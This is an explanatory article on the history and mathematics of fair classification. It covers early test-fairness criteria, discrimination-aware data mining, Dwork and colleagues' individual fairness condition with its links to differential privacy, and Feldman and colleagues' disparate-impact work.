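# Individual Fairness and Disparate Impact Removal: Dwork et al. (2012), Feldman et al. (2015) and What Followed

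## What did fair classification mean before 2012?

Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with discrimination in automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. Two papers set much of its vocabulary. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a decision system should treat similar people similarly. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned a rule of thumb from US employment law into a test for data sets and proposed a way to alter data that fail it. (These dates are for the first drafts; the papers were published in 2012 and 2015.) Psychologists who studied school and hiring tests had already written down most of the rival definitions of group fairness by 1976, and from 2008 computer scientists in Pisa and Eindhoven were developing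 methods to find discrimination in data and remove it.

### A bank, two neighbourhoods and a deleted column

A bank that automates its loan decisions uses a *classifier*, a program that takes the facts about an applicant and returns a category, here approve or refuse. The bank usually builds it by running a learning algorithm on past applications, so the classifier picks up whatever patterns linked the facts to the results. G is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. X is everything else on the application, Y is the true outcome (whether the applicant would repay) and D is the decision. In practice the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it uses its past approvals and refusals as Y in place of the true outcomes, the classifier learns to imitate the bank's earlier decisions.

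The obvious precaution is to delete G before training. Dwork and colleagues call this "fairness through blindness", and an invented example shows how it fails. Suppose 100 people from group a and 100 from group b applied for loans in the past, and both groups repay equally well. Loan officers approved 70 applicants from group a and 40 from group b. The bank deletes the group column, leaving address as the only information about each applicant. In group a, 90 applicants live in the north of town and 10 in the south, while in group b, 10 live in the north and 90 in the south. If the officers ignored address, they approved 67 of the 100 northerners (63 from group a and 4 from group b) and 43 of the 100 southerners. A classifier that approves wherever past approval was more likely than not will approve everyone in the north and refuse everyone in the south. It will therefore approve 90% of group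 a and 10% of group b, widening the gap from 30 percentage points to 80 without any record of who belongs to which group.

Deleting G did help slightly, since with G on file the same procedure would have approved everyone in group a and no one in group b. A gap remains however the bank uses the estimates, but its size varies. If the bank approved by lottery, with a 67% chance in the north and 43% in the south, the gap would be about 19 points, smaller than the gap in the officers' own decisions.

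Address is acting here as a *proxy*, a feature or combination of features that reveals the protected attribute after someone has removed it. Dwork and colleagues call this "redundant encoding". A proxy can be much less obvious than an address. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal 2009 study of Facebook friendships, which found that the preferences of a man's male friends could be used to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own entry would therefore hide very little. Some lawmakers recognised the problem much earlier. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984 covers less favourable treatment on the ground of a person's sex or of a characteristic that generally goes with it.

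Real data behave like the toy bank, though to varying degrees. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained a decision tree (a classifier made of successive yes-or-no questions) on four public data sets, with and without the protected attribute, and measured the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Data set | Gap with G (points) | Gap without G (points) | Change |
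| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 | −16.99 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 | −2.07 |
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 | −1.77 |
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 | +0.17 |

Deleting the sensitive attribute halved the gap in the Dutch data but barely changed it in the other three datasets. Kamiran and Calders call the gap's persistence the redlining effect, after the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour.

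Explaining what is wrong with a 90-to-10 split requires a fairness criterion. A *group* criterion compares some statistic of the decisions across groups. The simplest is *statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, under which every group receives each outcome at the same rate. The bank's approval rates differ by 80 percentage points, so it violates parity. An *individual* criterion compares people. Under such a criterion, it is unfair for two applicants who are equally likely to repay, one in the north and one in the south, to get opposite answers, whatever the overall approval rates. A decision rule can easily satisfy one kind of criterion and violate the other. For example, the bank could reach parity by approving the 50 safest applicants from group a and 50 chosen by lot from group b, but it might then reject a reliable applicant from group b and approve a less reliable one.

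### Test fairness, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred larger employers, and universities that take federal money, from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. School and employment tests immediately came under suspicion, and psychologists began measuring whether the tests discriminated. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, recovered this work for a machine-learning audience. Tests correspond closely to machine-learning classifiers. The questions are features, and the score R is usually a sum of the answers, perhaps weighted, as in a simple linear model. Setting a cutoff on R gives the decision D.

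The first definition compared individuals. Robert Guion, who worked on hiring, wrote in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it. Hutchinson and Mitchell class this as a special case of Dwork and colleagues' criterion. Guion also noted that employers can observe whether someone succeeds after being hired, but they can't observe the probability of success and have to estimate it with a model.

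T. Anne Cleary, at the Educational Testing Service, defined test bias by prediction errors for groups rather than for individuals. If a single straight line is used to predict all students' college grades from their test scores, the test is biased with respect to any group whose members consistently get better or worse grades than the line predicts. Cleary applied this definition to the SAT at three state-supported colleges, identifying students' race from an admissions office, a list of black students kept by the NAACP, and class photographs. She found little bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT *over*predicted black students' grades, which is also bias by Cleary's definition, but in the opposite direction from the one most critics of the test had in mind.

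Even if the same regression line fits every group, admission still depends on the cutoff. If one group scores lower on average, a single cutoff can admit far fewer of its members than would have succeeded. R. L. Thorndike therefore argued in 1971 that fairness should concern how a test is used. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group, and he accepted different cutoffs to achieve this. Other proposals soon followed, and they lead to different selection decisions in practice.

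Suppose instead that the groups repay at different rates, with 60 of the 100 applicants in group a able to repay and 30 of the 100 in group b. (All these figures are invented.) The bank ranks each group by score and approves the top 60 in group a, of whom 48 repay. It must then decide how far down group b's ranking to go.

| Criterion | What must match across groups | Value in group a | Approvals in group b | Of whom repay |
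| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linn, 1973 | Share of approved applicants who repay | 48/60 | 20 | 16 |
| Thorndike, 1971 | Approvals divided by number who would repay | 60/60 | 30 | 20 |
| Cole, 1973 | Share of would-be repayers who get a loan | 48/60 | 48 | 24 |
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants who get a loan | 60/100 | 60 | 26 |

The answer ranges from 20 to 60 loans, and there is a respectable argument for each row. Nancy Cole's criterion, now called *equal opportunity* in machine learning, requires equal true positive rates, meaning that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. Robert Linn's criterion is now called *predictive parity*, and Linn described it without recommending it. In 1976 Petersen and Novick added the pair of conditions now called *equalized odds*, which requires equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates.

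Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that the disagreement runs deep. Write ρ for a correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Darlington put the rival criteria in terms of how strongly the score may correlate with group membership, given how strongly the outcome does:

1. ρ(G,R) = ρ(G,Y) / ρ(R,Y), which restates Cleary's criterion
2. ρ(G,R) = ρ(G,Y), which restates Thorndike's
3. ρ(G,R) = ρ(G,Y) × ρ(R,Y), which says that group has no effect on the score once the outcome is known
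4. ρ(G,R) = 0

Suppose group membership correlates with the outcome at 0.2 and the test predicts the outcome at 0.5. The four criteria then allow a correlation between group and score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome do not correlate at all. Under Cleary's criterion, oddly, the worse the test, the *more* it may correlate with group. If the test's correlation with the outcome fell to 0.1, the formula would require an impossible correlation of 2 between group and score. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the translation into correlations holds only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution, a caveat Darlington left out. The fourth criterion is a weakened form of statistical parity, with zero correlation standing in for full independence. Darlington called it "starkly simple" and did not dwell on it, but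 it was in print forty years before Dwork and colleagues wrote.

Thorndike also wrote that a definition of fairness based on individuals' predicted results and one based on the distribution of results in groups "will always be in conflict", a conclusion machine-learning researchers reached again in the 2010s.

Work on fairness formulas more or less stopped after a special journal issue in March 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this partly to there being too many definitions and no agreed way to choose among them. Several participants had come to think that the choice was a matter of values, which no statistic could settle. Petersen and Novick wanted to drop the parity criteria and weigh social benefits directly. In 2001, Cole found that three decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness. One practical offshoot was race-norming, in which the US Employment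 Service converted test scores into percentiles within each person's own ethnic group. The service began doing this in 1981, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Feldman and colleagues' method of repairing data also ranks people within their own group.

### Discrimination-aware data mining, 2008 to 2012

The second tradition started in data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, wanted to detect discrimination in records of past decisions, and Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, worked the method out at length. They extract rules of the form "if these facts hold, the decision is usually this". The *confidence* of a rule is the share of cases meeting its conditions that get the decision it predicts. To test for discrimination, they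 add a protected characteristic to a rule's conditions and see how much the confidence rises. In their example, people in New York get a bad credit rating 25% of the time and black people in New York 75% of the time. The ratio of the second figure to the first, 3, is the rule's *extended lift*. An analyst chooses a threshold, α, and flags every rule whose extended lift is at least α.

The cleverer part handles data with no column for race. Suppose the records show that 95% of applicants from one New York ZIP code get a bad rating, and census figures show that 80% of the people there are black. Out of 100 applicants, then, 95 got the bad rating and 5 escaped it. Even if all 5 who escaped were black, 75 of the 80 black applicants still got the bad rating, which is 94%. Against the city's 25%, that is a lift of at least 3.7, and the analyst has derived it without seeing anybody's race. (White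 residents of that ZIP code may do just as badly. The comparison is with the whole city, so the method measures the burden that falls on black applicants through their address, which is what redlining means.)

Ruggieri and colleagues tried the method on the German credit data, which covers 1,000 bank customers with good or bad ratings. Among people who wanted credit for a used car, all the older women who were not single had bad ratings, about six times the average rate for that purpose. But the rule covers only three women, 0.3% of the records. With the minimum coverage set that low, the search produced 20 million rules that mention a protected group, and some of them will look alarming by chance. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) had already added tests of statistical significance.

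Another of their examples shows a weakness of any ratio measure. In one small category of customers, 96.3% got a good rating overall, compared with 84.6% of the women who were not single. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, which looks mild, but the corresponding rates of bad ratings are 3.7% and 15.4%, a ratio above 4. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore check the ratios for both outcomes whenever there are only two. The US four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact, uses only the favourable outcome.

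In Eindhoven, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders tried to prevent classifiers trained on biased records from reproducing the bias. They measure discrimination as the favoured group's rate of positive decisions minus the other group's, which is the distance from statistical parity, although they do not use the term. Their first method, from 2009, relabels some of the training data. The 2011 article illustrates it with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women were hired, a gap of 40 percentage points. The number of pairs to relabel is the gap times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total: 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. A preliminary classifier scores everyone. The method then relabels the rejected woman with the highest score (40%) as hired and the hired man with the lowest (69%) as rejected. Each group now has three hires out of five, the total number of hires is unchanged,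 and the final classifier is trained on the altered records.

Changing people's recorded results is rather drastic, so Kamiran and Calders also offer *reweighing*, which leaves the labels alone. Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of sex and result if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. Half the applicants are women and 60% of applicants were hired, so under independence hired women would make up 30% of the records. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Hired men get 0.75, rejected women 0.67 and rejected men 2. A third method gets a similar effect by duplicating some records and dropping others, starting with the borderline cases.

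On the US census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the third method cut a decision tree's gap between men and women from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Kamiran and Calders prove that a *perfect* predictor must lose accuracy in proportion to the gap it closes, about 0.44 points per point of gap with this mix of men and women. The tree lost only about 0.13, presumably because the method changes borderline cases, where the tree was already unreliable. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the unaltered records. If those records come from biased decisions, some of the lost accuracy comes from the classifier no longer copying the bias, as both they and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. In the census data, though, the label is a person's income, not an employer's decision, so a tree pushed towards parity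 gets some incomes wrong.

Calders and Sicco Verwer tried three other methods in 2010, all for naive Bayes, a classifier that combines evidence from each feature as if the features were unrelated. The first shifted the probability of a positive decision after training. The second trained a separate model for each group and balanced the two. The third added a hidden variable for the label an unbiased process would have given, which the algorithm infers. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues changed the training itself in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012). Training normally minimizes errors, and they added a penalty that grows as decisions depend more on the protected attribute. They applied it to logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. A larger penalty reduces the dependence and, they report, also reduces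 accuracy.

Later writers sort these methods by the stage at which they are applied. Relabelling and reweighing are *pre-processing* because they change the data before training. The penalty is *in-processing*, and shifting a finished model's outputs is *post-processing*. In all three classes, the methods for preventing discrimination mostly aimed at statistical parity, meaning decisions that do not depend on G.

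### Two lines that did not meet

By late 2011 the data-mining researchers were an organised field. In October Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues (2011) published *Big data mining, fairness and privacy*, a vision statement for joint research signed by computer scientists and legal scholars from half a dozen European universities and beyond. The draft of *Fairness Through Awareness* is dated 30 November. Its 22 references include work on differential privacy (a way of limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person), the geometry of metric spaces, John Rawls on justice and two articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. It cites none of the data-mining or test-fairness papers. Kamiran and Calders's article, which appeared online on 3 December, does not cite Dwork and colleagues.

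Statistical parity predates Dwork et al. (2012). Darlington described a version of it in 1971, and the Eindhoven group had used it as a target, under various names, since 2009. Dwork and colleagues featured it prominently to argue that it was inadequate by itself.

Feldman et al. (2015) credit Kamishima, Calders, Kamiran and the Pisa group as well as Dwork. They explain that earlier repairs had mostly changed the labels in the training data, while their method changes the features X and leaves the labels as they are. They also note that Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had already studied the four-fifths rule as one of a larger family of measures.

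In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, working in Pisa, proposed a test similar to the individual criterion. It compares a person's nearest neighbours in the data inside the protected group with those outside it, and counts the person as a victim of discrimination if the two sets fared very differently. The test looks for discrimination in decisions already made. Dwork and colleagues made the comparison of similar people a constraint on the classifier itself, the *Lipschitz condition*, under which two people's chances of each outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them.

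## How does "treat similar people similarly" become an algorithm?

Dwork and colleagues start from a set of people and a set of possible outcomes, such as "approve" and "refuse" or a dozen credit-card offers. A classifier gives each person x a probability distribution over the outcomes, written M(x), and a random draw from M(x) determines x's outcome. If the only outcomes are "approve" and "refuse", M(x) amounts to a probability of approval.

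Someone also has to supply a *similarity metric*, a number d(x, y) for every pair of people that says how different they are for the decision at hand. (Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and the public to argue over it.) The mathematics asks little of this number. It can't be negative, x must be as far from y as y is from x, and everyone is at distance 0 from themselves. Two different people can also be at distance 0, for example two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute G. The Lipschitz condition then says that, for every pair,

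distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

People at distance 0 must have identical chances, and the further apart two people are, the more their chances may differ. The metric does not determine who deserves the better outcome. A lender looking for customers with poor credit can use the same metric of creditworthiness as one looking for customers with good credit. If two applicants are 0.2 apart, the condition lets the first lender favour the less creditworthy applicant by as much as it lets the second favour the other.

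### Why the outcome is a lottery

Suppose a bank approves everyone with a credit score of 650 or more. Applicants with 649 and 651 are nearly identical, yet their chances of approval are 0 and 100 percent. If the metric is the gap between two scores divided by 100, capped at 1, these applicants are 0.02 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 2 percentage points. The bank can comply by raising the chance of approval steadily from 0 percent at a score of 600 to 100 percent at 700, one percentage point for each point of score.

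Yes/no rules can't reproduce that ramp exactly, even if the bank picks among several at random. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove this for any finite collection of rules, provided that people can differ by arbitrarily small amounts and that at least one rule doesn't give everyone the same answer. If the bank draws one of 100 cutoffs at random, two applicants on either side of a single cutoff have a 1% chance of getting opposite answers, however close together they are.

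A classifier that satisfies the condition always exists, because the bank can give every applicant the same chance of approval, for example by approving everyone or refusing everyone.

One problem with lotteries is that a rejected applicant can try again, and someone with a 40% chance who applies five times has a 92% chance of being approved at least once. Another is that applicants with equal chances can still get different results. If the bank draws separately for two applicants whose chances are 60% and 40%, they get opposite answers 52% of the time. Wu and colleagues analyse a simple remedy, which is to draw one random threshold and approve everyone whose chance is at least that high. The two applicants then get opposite answers only 20% of the time, the minimum possible given their chances, and a second application gets the same answer as the first. However, the total number of approvals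 can vary widely. If everyone's chance is 50%, a single threshold approves either everybody or nobody. Wu and colleagues also give a compromise method that keeps the totals steadier but slightly loosens the fairness guarantee.

### Two ways to compare lotteries

The left side of the condition needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and Dwork and colleagues offer two. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. With two outcomes, it is the difference between the two chances of approval. The other measure, which they call the relative ℓ∞ metric, is a *log-ratio distance*. It is the largest value, over all outcomes, of the natural logarithm of the larger probability divided by the smaller.

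Suppose Ana and Ben are the only applicants, d(Ana, Ben) = 0.2, and the bank wants to approve Ana and refuse Ben. Its loss is the fraction of applicants who get the wrong decision. If Ana's chance of approval is p and Ben's is q, the expected loss is (1 − p + q) / 2, so the bank wants p − q to be as large as possible.

Under total variation the gap can be at most 0.2, so the loss is 0.4. Under the log-ratio distance, no probability may be more than e^0.2, or about 1.22, times its counterpart. This applies to refusals as well as approvals, so p ≤ 1.22q and 1 − q ≤ 1.22(1 − p). The gap is widest when both are equalities, which gives p = 0.55 and q = 0.45.

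| Constraint | Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Gap | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Log-ratio distance | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Same lottery for both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two measures differ most when probabilities are small. Total variation gives the same distance, 0.2, whether Ana's and Ben's chances are 20% and zero or 60% and 40%. The log-ratio distance rules out the first pair, since the ratio of 20% to zero is infinite. Chances of 11% and 1% are only 0.1 apart in total variation but 2.4 apart by the log-ratio. This matters for advertising, where any one person's chance of seeing a given ad is usually low, and a difference of a few percentage points can mean that one person sees the ad and the other almost never does.

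The choice of distance also affects how the metric must be scaled. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the metric has to run from 0 for the most similar people to about 1 for the least similar. The log-ratio distance has no upper limit, so the metric can use values well below 1 for similar people and large values for dissimilar ones. A value of 5, for example, allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 148, which is hardly a constraint. Dwork and colleagues think the log-ratio may be the better choice for this reason. It is also stricter, because any classifier that satisfies the condition under the log-ratio satisfies it under total variation with the same metric.

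### The linear program

The bank's own aims enter through a *loss function* L(x, a), which says how much the vendor loses if person x gets outcome a. (*Vendor* is Dwork and colleagues' word for whoever wants people classified.) The function can be anything. The problem is then to choose a distribution M(x) for every person so as to

- minimise the average, over all people x, of the expected loss when x's outcome comes from M(x)
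- subject to: distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people
- and: each M(x) is a probability distribution, with no negative entries and a sum of 1

The unknowns are the probabilities, one for each combination of person and outcome. The loss is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and the fairness constraints are also linear in them. For the log-ratio, x's probability of an outcome can be at most e^d(x, y) times y's, and e^d(x, y) is a constant because the metric is fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues' fairness problem is therefore a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that solvers can handle in time polynomial in its size.

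The program's size is a problem, though. With 200 applicants and two outcomes, it has 200 unknown approval probabilities and 19,900 pairs of people, each with two inequalities under total variation. A million applicants make about 500 billion pairs. The program also covers only the applicants included in it, so the bank has to find a way to extend the classifier to each new applicant. Dwork and colleagues mention this difficulty but don't solve it.

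### A credit-card page

The running example comes from *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, an August 2010 article in The Wall Street Journal. Emily Steel and Julia Angwin reported that Capital One was using a tracking company called x+1 to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. In a fifth of a second, x+1 analysed the information passing between the visitor's computer and the page, worked out a location, and used Nielsen market research data to place the visitor in one of 66 demographic groups. One of the Journal's eight testers, a Colorado Springs mother whom x+1 put in a group called "White Picket Fences", saw cards for people with "average" credit. Another, a building contractor in Avon, Colorado, saw a card with no annual fee and an initial interest rate of 0%.

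Capital One told the Journal that it was only suggesting products and that visitors could apply for any card. x+1 said its credit-card services used no data on gender, ethnicity or age, which is an example of fairness through blindness. An official at the Federal Trade Commission said that *steering*, meaning guiding members of a protected group towards worse terms, could break the law.

In Dwork and colleagues' version, x+1 is the trusted *data owner* and Capital One is the vendor, which need not be trusted. In a talk on this work, Hardt called the vendor "unknown, untrusted, un-auditable". The vendor gives its loss function to the data owner, which solves the linear program with the public metric, draws a category for each visitor, and passes only that category to the vendor.

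This division of labour works because the Lipschitz condition still holds after *post-processing*. If the vendor's treatment of a visitor depends only on the category and possibly some random numbers of its own, two visitors at distance 0.2 have chances of any given outcome that differ by at most 0.2. This is true whatever methods the vendor uses, so no regulator has to inspect them.

The guarantee would not have held for the real system, because the code that reached Capital One's site during the Journal's tests also contained the visitor's town, income band and education. A vendor with that information can treat two people in the same category differently. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a privacy group, calculated for the Journal that the contractor's town and demographic group together narrowed him down to one of about 64 people in the world.

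Dwork and colleagues' scheme trusts the data owner to ensure fairness, and that trust also looks less justified now. In 2022 Meta, which would be the data owner in that scheme, settled US Department of Justice allegations of discriminatory advertising by changing its system for delivering housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the change reduced the disparities it targeted but raised what advertisers pay for each person reached, so a given budget shows housing ads to fewer people. The settlement allows Meta to close gaps by cutting everyone's access. The Lipschitz condition allows this too, since a platform can satisfy it by showing an ad to nobody, though the linear program would choose that only if the vendor's loss function favoured it.

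Advertisers in an ad network also compete for the same space on a page. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that advertisers who each satisfy the condition can violate it together. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, so the employer's metric puts them at distance 0, and the employer bids to show each of them its ad with probability 0.8. A grocery service bids for the first person with probability 0.7 and for the second with probability 0.2, which its own metric allows because the two shop differently. If the grocer wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job ad with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

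Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to first pick an advertiser by a lottery with the same odds for everyone, then run that advertiser's classifier. With a fair coin, both people see the job ad with probability 0.4. But more ad slots stay empty. The first person now sees no ad 25% of the time instead of 6%, and the second 50% instead of 16%.

Auctions can treat similar people differently even when each advertiser bids nearly the same amount for them. If one advertiser bids $1.01 for the first user and $0.99 for the second, and a rival bids $1.00 for both, the two users see different ads. As with a credit-score cutoff, a small difference changes the outcome. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) identifies this as a basic conflict between individual fairness and any auction in which the highest bid wins.

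### The list of evils

An appendix to Dwork and colleagues' paper lists six practices they want to prevent. They state in the introduction that their framework prevents these practices, but that depends on the metric.

| Practice | What the vendor does | How the condition bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit discrimination | Checks membership of the protected group and gives members a worse outcome | Blocks it if people who differ only in G are at distance 0 |
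| Redundant encoding | Tests for a proxy instead | Blocks it if the metric ignores the proxy |
| Redlining | Denies services to a neighbourhood because of who lives there | Blocks it if address does not add distance |
| Cutting off a segment | Drops a part of the population where the group is over-represented, though perhaps not a majority | Blocks it only if the metric puts the segment close to everyone else |
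| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Picks unqualified members of the group, on purpose or through carelessness, and so builds a bad track record | Qualified members must get about the same chances as equally qualified outsiders |
| Reverse tokenism | Rejects one outstanding outsider, as evidence that rejected members of the group suffered no discrimination | The vendor must treat everyone similar to that outsider almost as badly |

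The Lipschitz condition does not always prevent the fourth practice, as a counterexample from Dwork and colleagues shows. Suppose the protected group is 10% of the population, and the metric divides everyone by credit score into a low cluster and a high cluster that are far apart. The low cluster holds 90% of the protected group and an equal number of other people, who are 10% of the rest. The vendor is supposed to show the low cluster an ad with modest terms, but a hostile vendor can replace it with a message so insulting that everyone who sees it leaves. This drives away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else. The vendor still satisfies the Lipschitz condition because it treats everyone within each cluster the same.

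Dwork and colleagues respond by requiring statistical parity as well and relaxing the Lipschitz condition for pairs of people from different groups. They also prove that the Lipschitz condition alone implies parity when the two groups are close under the metric.

### Privacy as a special case

Dwork was one of the inventors of *differential privacy*, and the fairness condition has the same form. A hospital that publishes statistics about its patients can add randomness to them so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the database. The statistics are ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

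Differential privacy is the Lipschitz condition with databases in place of people and published answers in place of outcomes. The distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that appear in one but not the other, and the log-ratio measures the distance between distributions. Databases that differ in one record are at distance ε, so the condition caps the ratio of their probabilities of producing any given answer at e^ε, exactly as differential privacy requires. If the loss is the error in the published answer, the fairness linear program finds the most accurate private method.

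Individual fairness differs from differential privacy in its metric. Differential privacy uses the same metric for every task, the number of records that differ between two databases, which requires no judgement about anyone. Individual fairness needs a metric for each task, so someone has to decide what makes two people similar for a loan and decide again for a job.

### What fairness costs when people differ in many ways

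The link to privacy also gave Dwork and colleagues a faster method than the linear program. The *exponential mechanism*, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar devised for privacy in 2007, picks an option at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's score. In the fairness version, the options are people. Each person x gets a randomly drawn stand-in y, with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), so close stand-ins are more likely than distant ones. The vendor then treats x as if x were y. The data owner needs only the distances from x to everybody else and doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem.

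This does not quite satisfy the Lipschitz condition under the log-ratio distance, although Dwork and colleagues state that it does. To turn the weights into probabilities, the data owner divides them by their sum, which differs from person to person. Suppose Ana is at distance 0.2 from each of 100 other applicants, who are all at distance 0 from each other. She draws herself as her stand-in with probability 1.21%, and each of the others draws her with probability 0.81%. The ratio is 1.49, but the condition allows at most 1.22.

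Smith's (2023) lecture notes, *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*, explain the error. The weights and their sum can each change by the permitted factor, so the probabilities can change by its square. The standard fix is to halve the exponent and use e^(−d(x, y)/2). A theorem in *Privacy-Compatibility For General Utility Metrics* (2010) has the same factor of 2. The error affects the constants in Dwork and colleagues' results but not the conclusions.

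The typical distance between a person and their stand-in measures how badly the mechanism misrepresents people to the vendor. This distance depends on the *doubling dimension* of the metric. A ball is everyone within a given distance of some person, and the doubling dimension is the smallest k for which 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. On a line, two half-length intervals cover any interval, so k is 1. It increases with the number of independent ways in which people can differ.

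In many dimensions, almost everyone is far from Ana. If people fill a k-dimensional space evenly, the number at distance r from her grows like r^(k−1), while the weight on each of them shrinks like e^(−r/2), so the average distance to the stand-in is 2k. That is 6 units in three dimensions and 40 in twenty, and the fairness constraint has almost no effect on how differently two people 40 units apart can be treated. If everyone in the population is much less than 40 units apart, the stand-in is close to a random draw, and the vendor learns almost nothing about Ana.

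Dwork and colleagues prove that the average distance stays below a constant if k is fixed and people are not packed too closely together, but their bound grows at least exponentially with k. They also prove that in some populations, the average distance must grow at least in proportion to k for any classifier that satisfies the log-ratio condition.

The lower bound follows from a packing argument. Suppose each person draws a nearby stand-in at least half the time. With enough dimensions, there can be 4^k people within distance k of Ana who are all more than k/2 from one another. Because Ana is within distance k of each of them, she must draw a stand-in from each of their neighbourhoods with probability at least e^(−k)/2. The neighbourhoods don't overlap, so her probabilities add up to about 4^k × e^(−k)/2, up to a constant factor. For large k that is more than 1, which is impossible.

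Dwork and colleagues left open whether the gap between the exponential upper bound and the linear lower bound could be closed. Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2024) in effect closed it in *Metric Geometry of the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff*, a paper about private synthetic data that never mentions fairness. Their condition, metric privacy, is the Lipschitz condition under the log-ratio distance. They run the exponential mechanism with the halved exponent, but choose stand-ins only from a subset of points spaced some distance s apart, so that many distant candidates can't outweigh the few close ones. In a space of doubling dimension k, their result with a spacing proportional to k caps the expected distance at a constant times k. They prove this for every person, whereas Dwork and colleagues considered only the average.

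The loss due to fairness in this setting is therefore proportional to the dimension. But this setting is demanding because the vendor wants an accurate picture of each person in every respect that the metric counts. A bank that cares only about repayment doesn't need that. Its ramp from 600 to 700 is just as wide if the metric also counts twenty other characteristics, and its loss depends on how many applicants have scores on the ramp. Dwork and colleagues say many metrics in machine learning have low doubling dimension, but they don't measure it for any real population of applicants.

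## When does fairness to individuals produce equal outcomes for groups?

The Lipschitz condition compares pairs of people, while statistical parity compares whole groups. To connect the two, Dwork and colleagues define parity for classifiers that assign each person a lottery over outcomes. They average the outcome probabilities across the protected group and across everyone else, then take the total variation distance between the two averages. If this distance is at most ε, the classifier satisfies statistical parity "up to bias ε". When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, this distance is the gap between the two groups' approval rates.

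Under exact parity, where the bias is 0, a person's outcome also reveals nothing about their group. Dwork and colleagues state that approximate parity hides group membership almost as well, but this is wrong for rare outcomes. If 2% of one group and 1% of an equally large group see an advertisement, the bias is only 0.01, yet two-thirds of the people who see it come from the first group.

### Three ways to reach parity unfairly

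Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which parity holds but individuals are still treated unfairly. In an appendix, Feldman and colleagues argue that US discrimination law can already handle such cases. That law covers both *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination, and *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice has widely different results for different groups without sufficient justification.

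In the first example, *reduced utility*, the most talented students in the protected group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. A firm that wants talented people but doesn't know this recruits from finance. If half of each group studies finance, the firm hires from both groups at equal rates, but it hires from the less talented half of the protected group.

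Feldman and colleagues suggest testing hiring rates for each combination of group and field. The test would show that the firm hires no engineers from either the protected group or the other group. If the firm corrected its mistake, two of the four combinations would still have a hiring rate of zero. An analyst can't use these rates to tell the two policies apart without already knowing where the talent is, which is what a similarity metric is meant to supply. The law wouldn't help much either. Feldman and colleagues accept that a characteristic such as a student's grades has no legal protection, so a disparity that depends on it may not be illegal. Using group membership to correct the mistake might itself be disparate treatment, although they doubt that anyone would sue if nobody had suffered an injustice.

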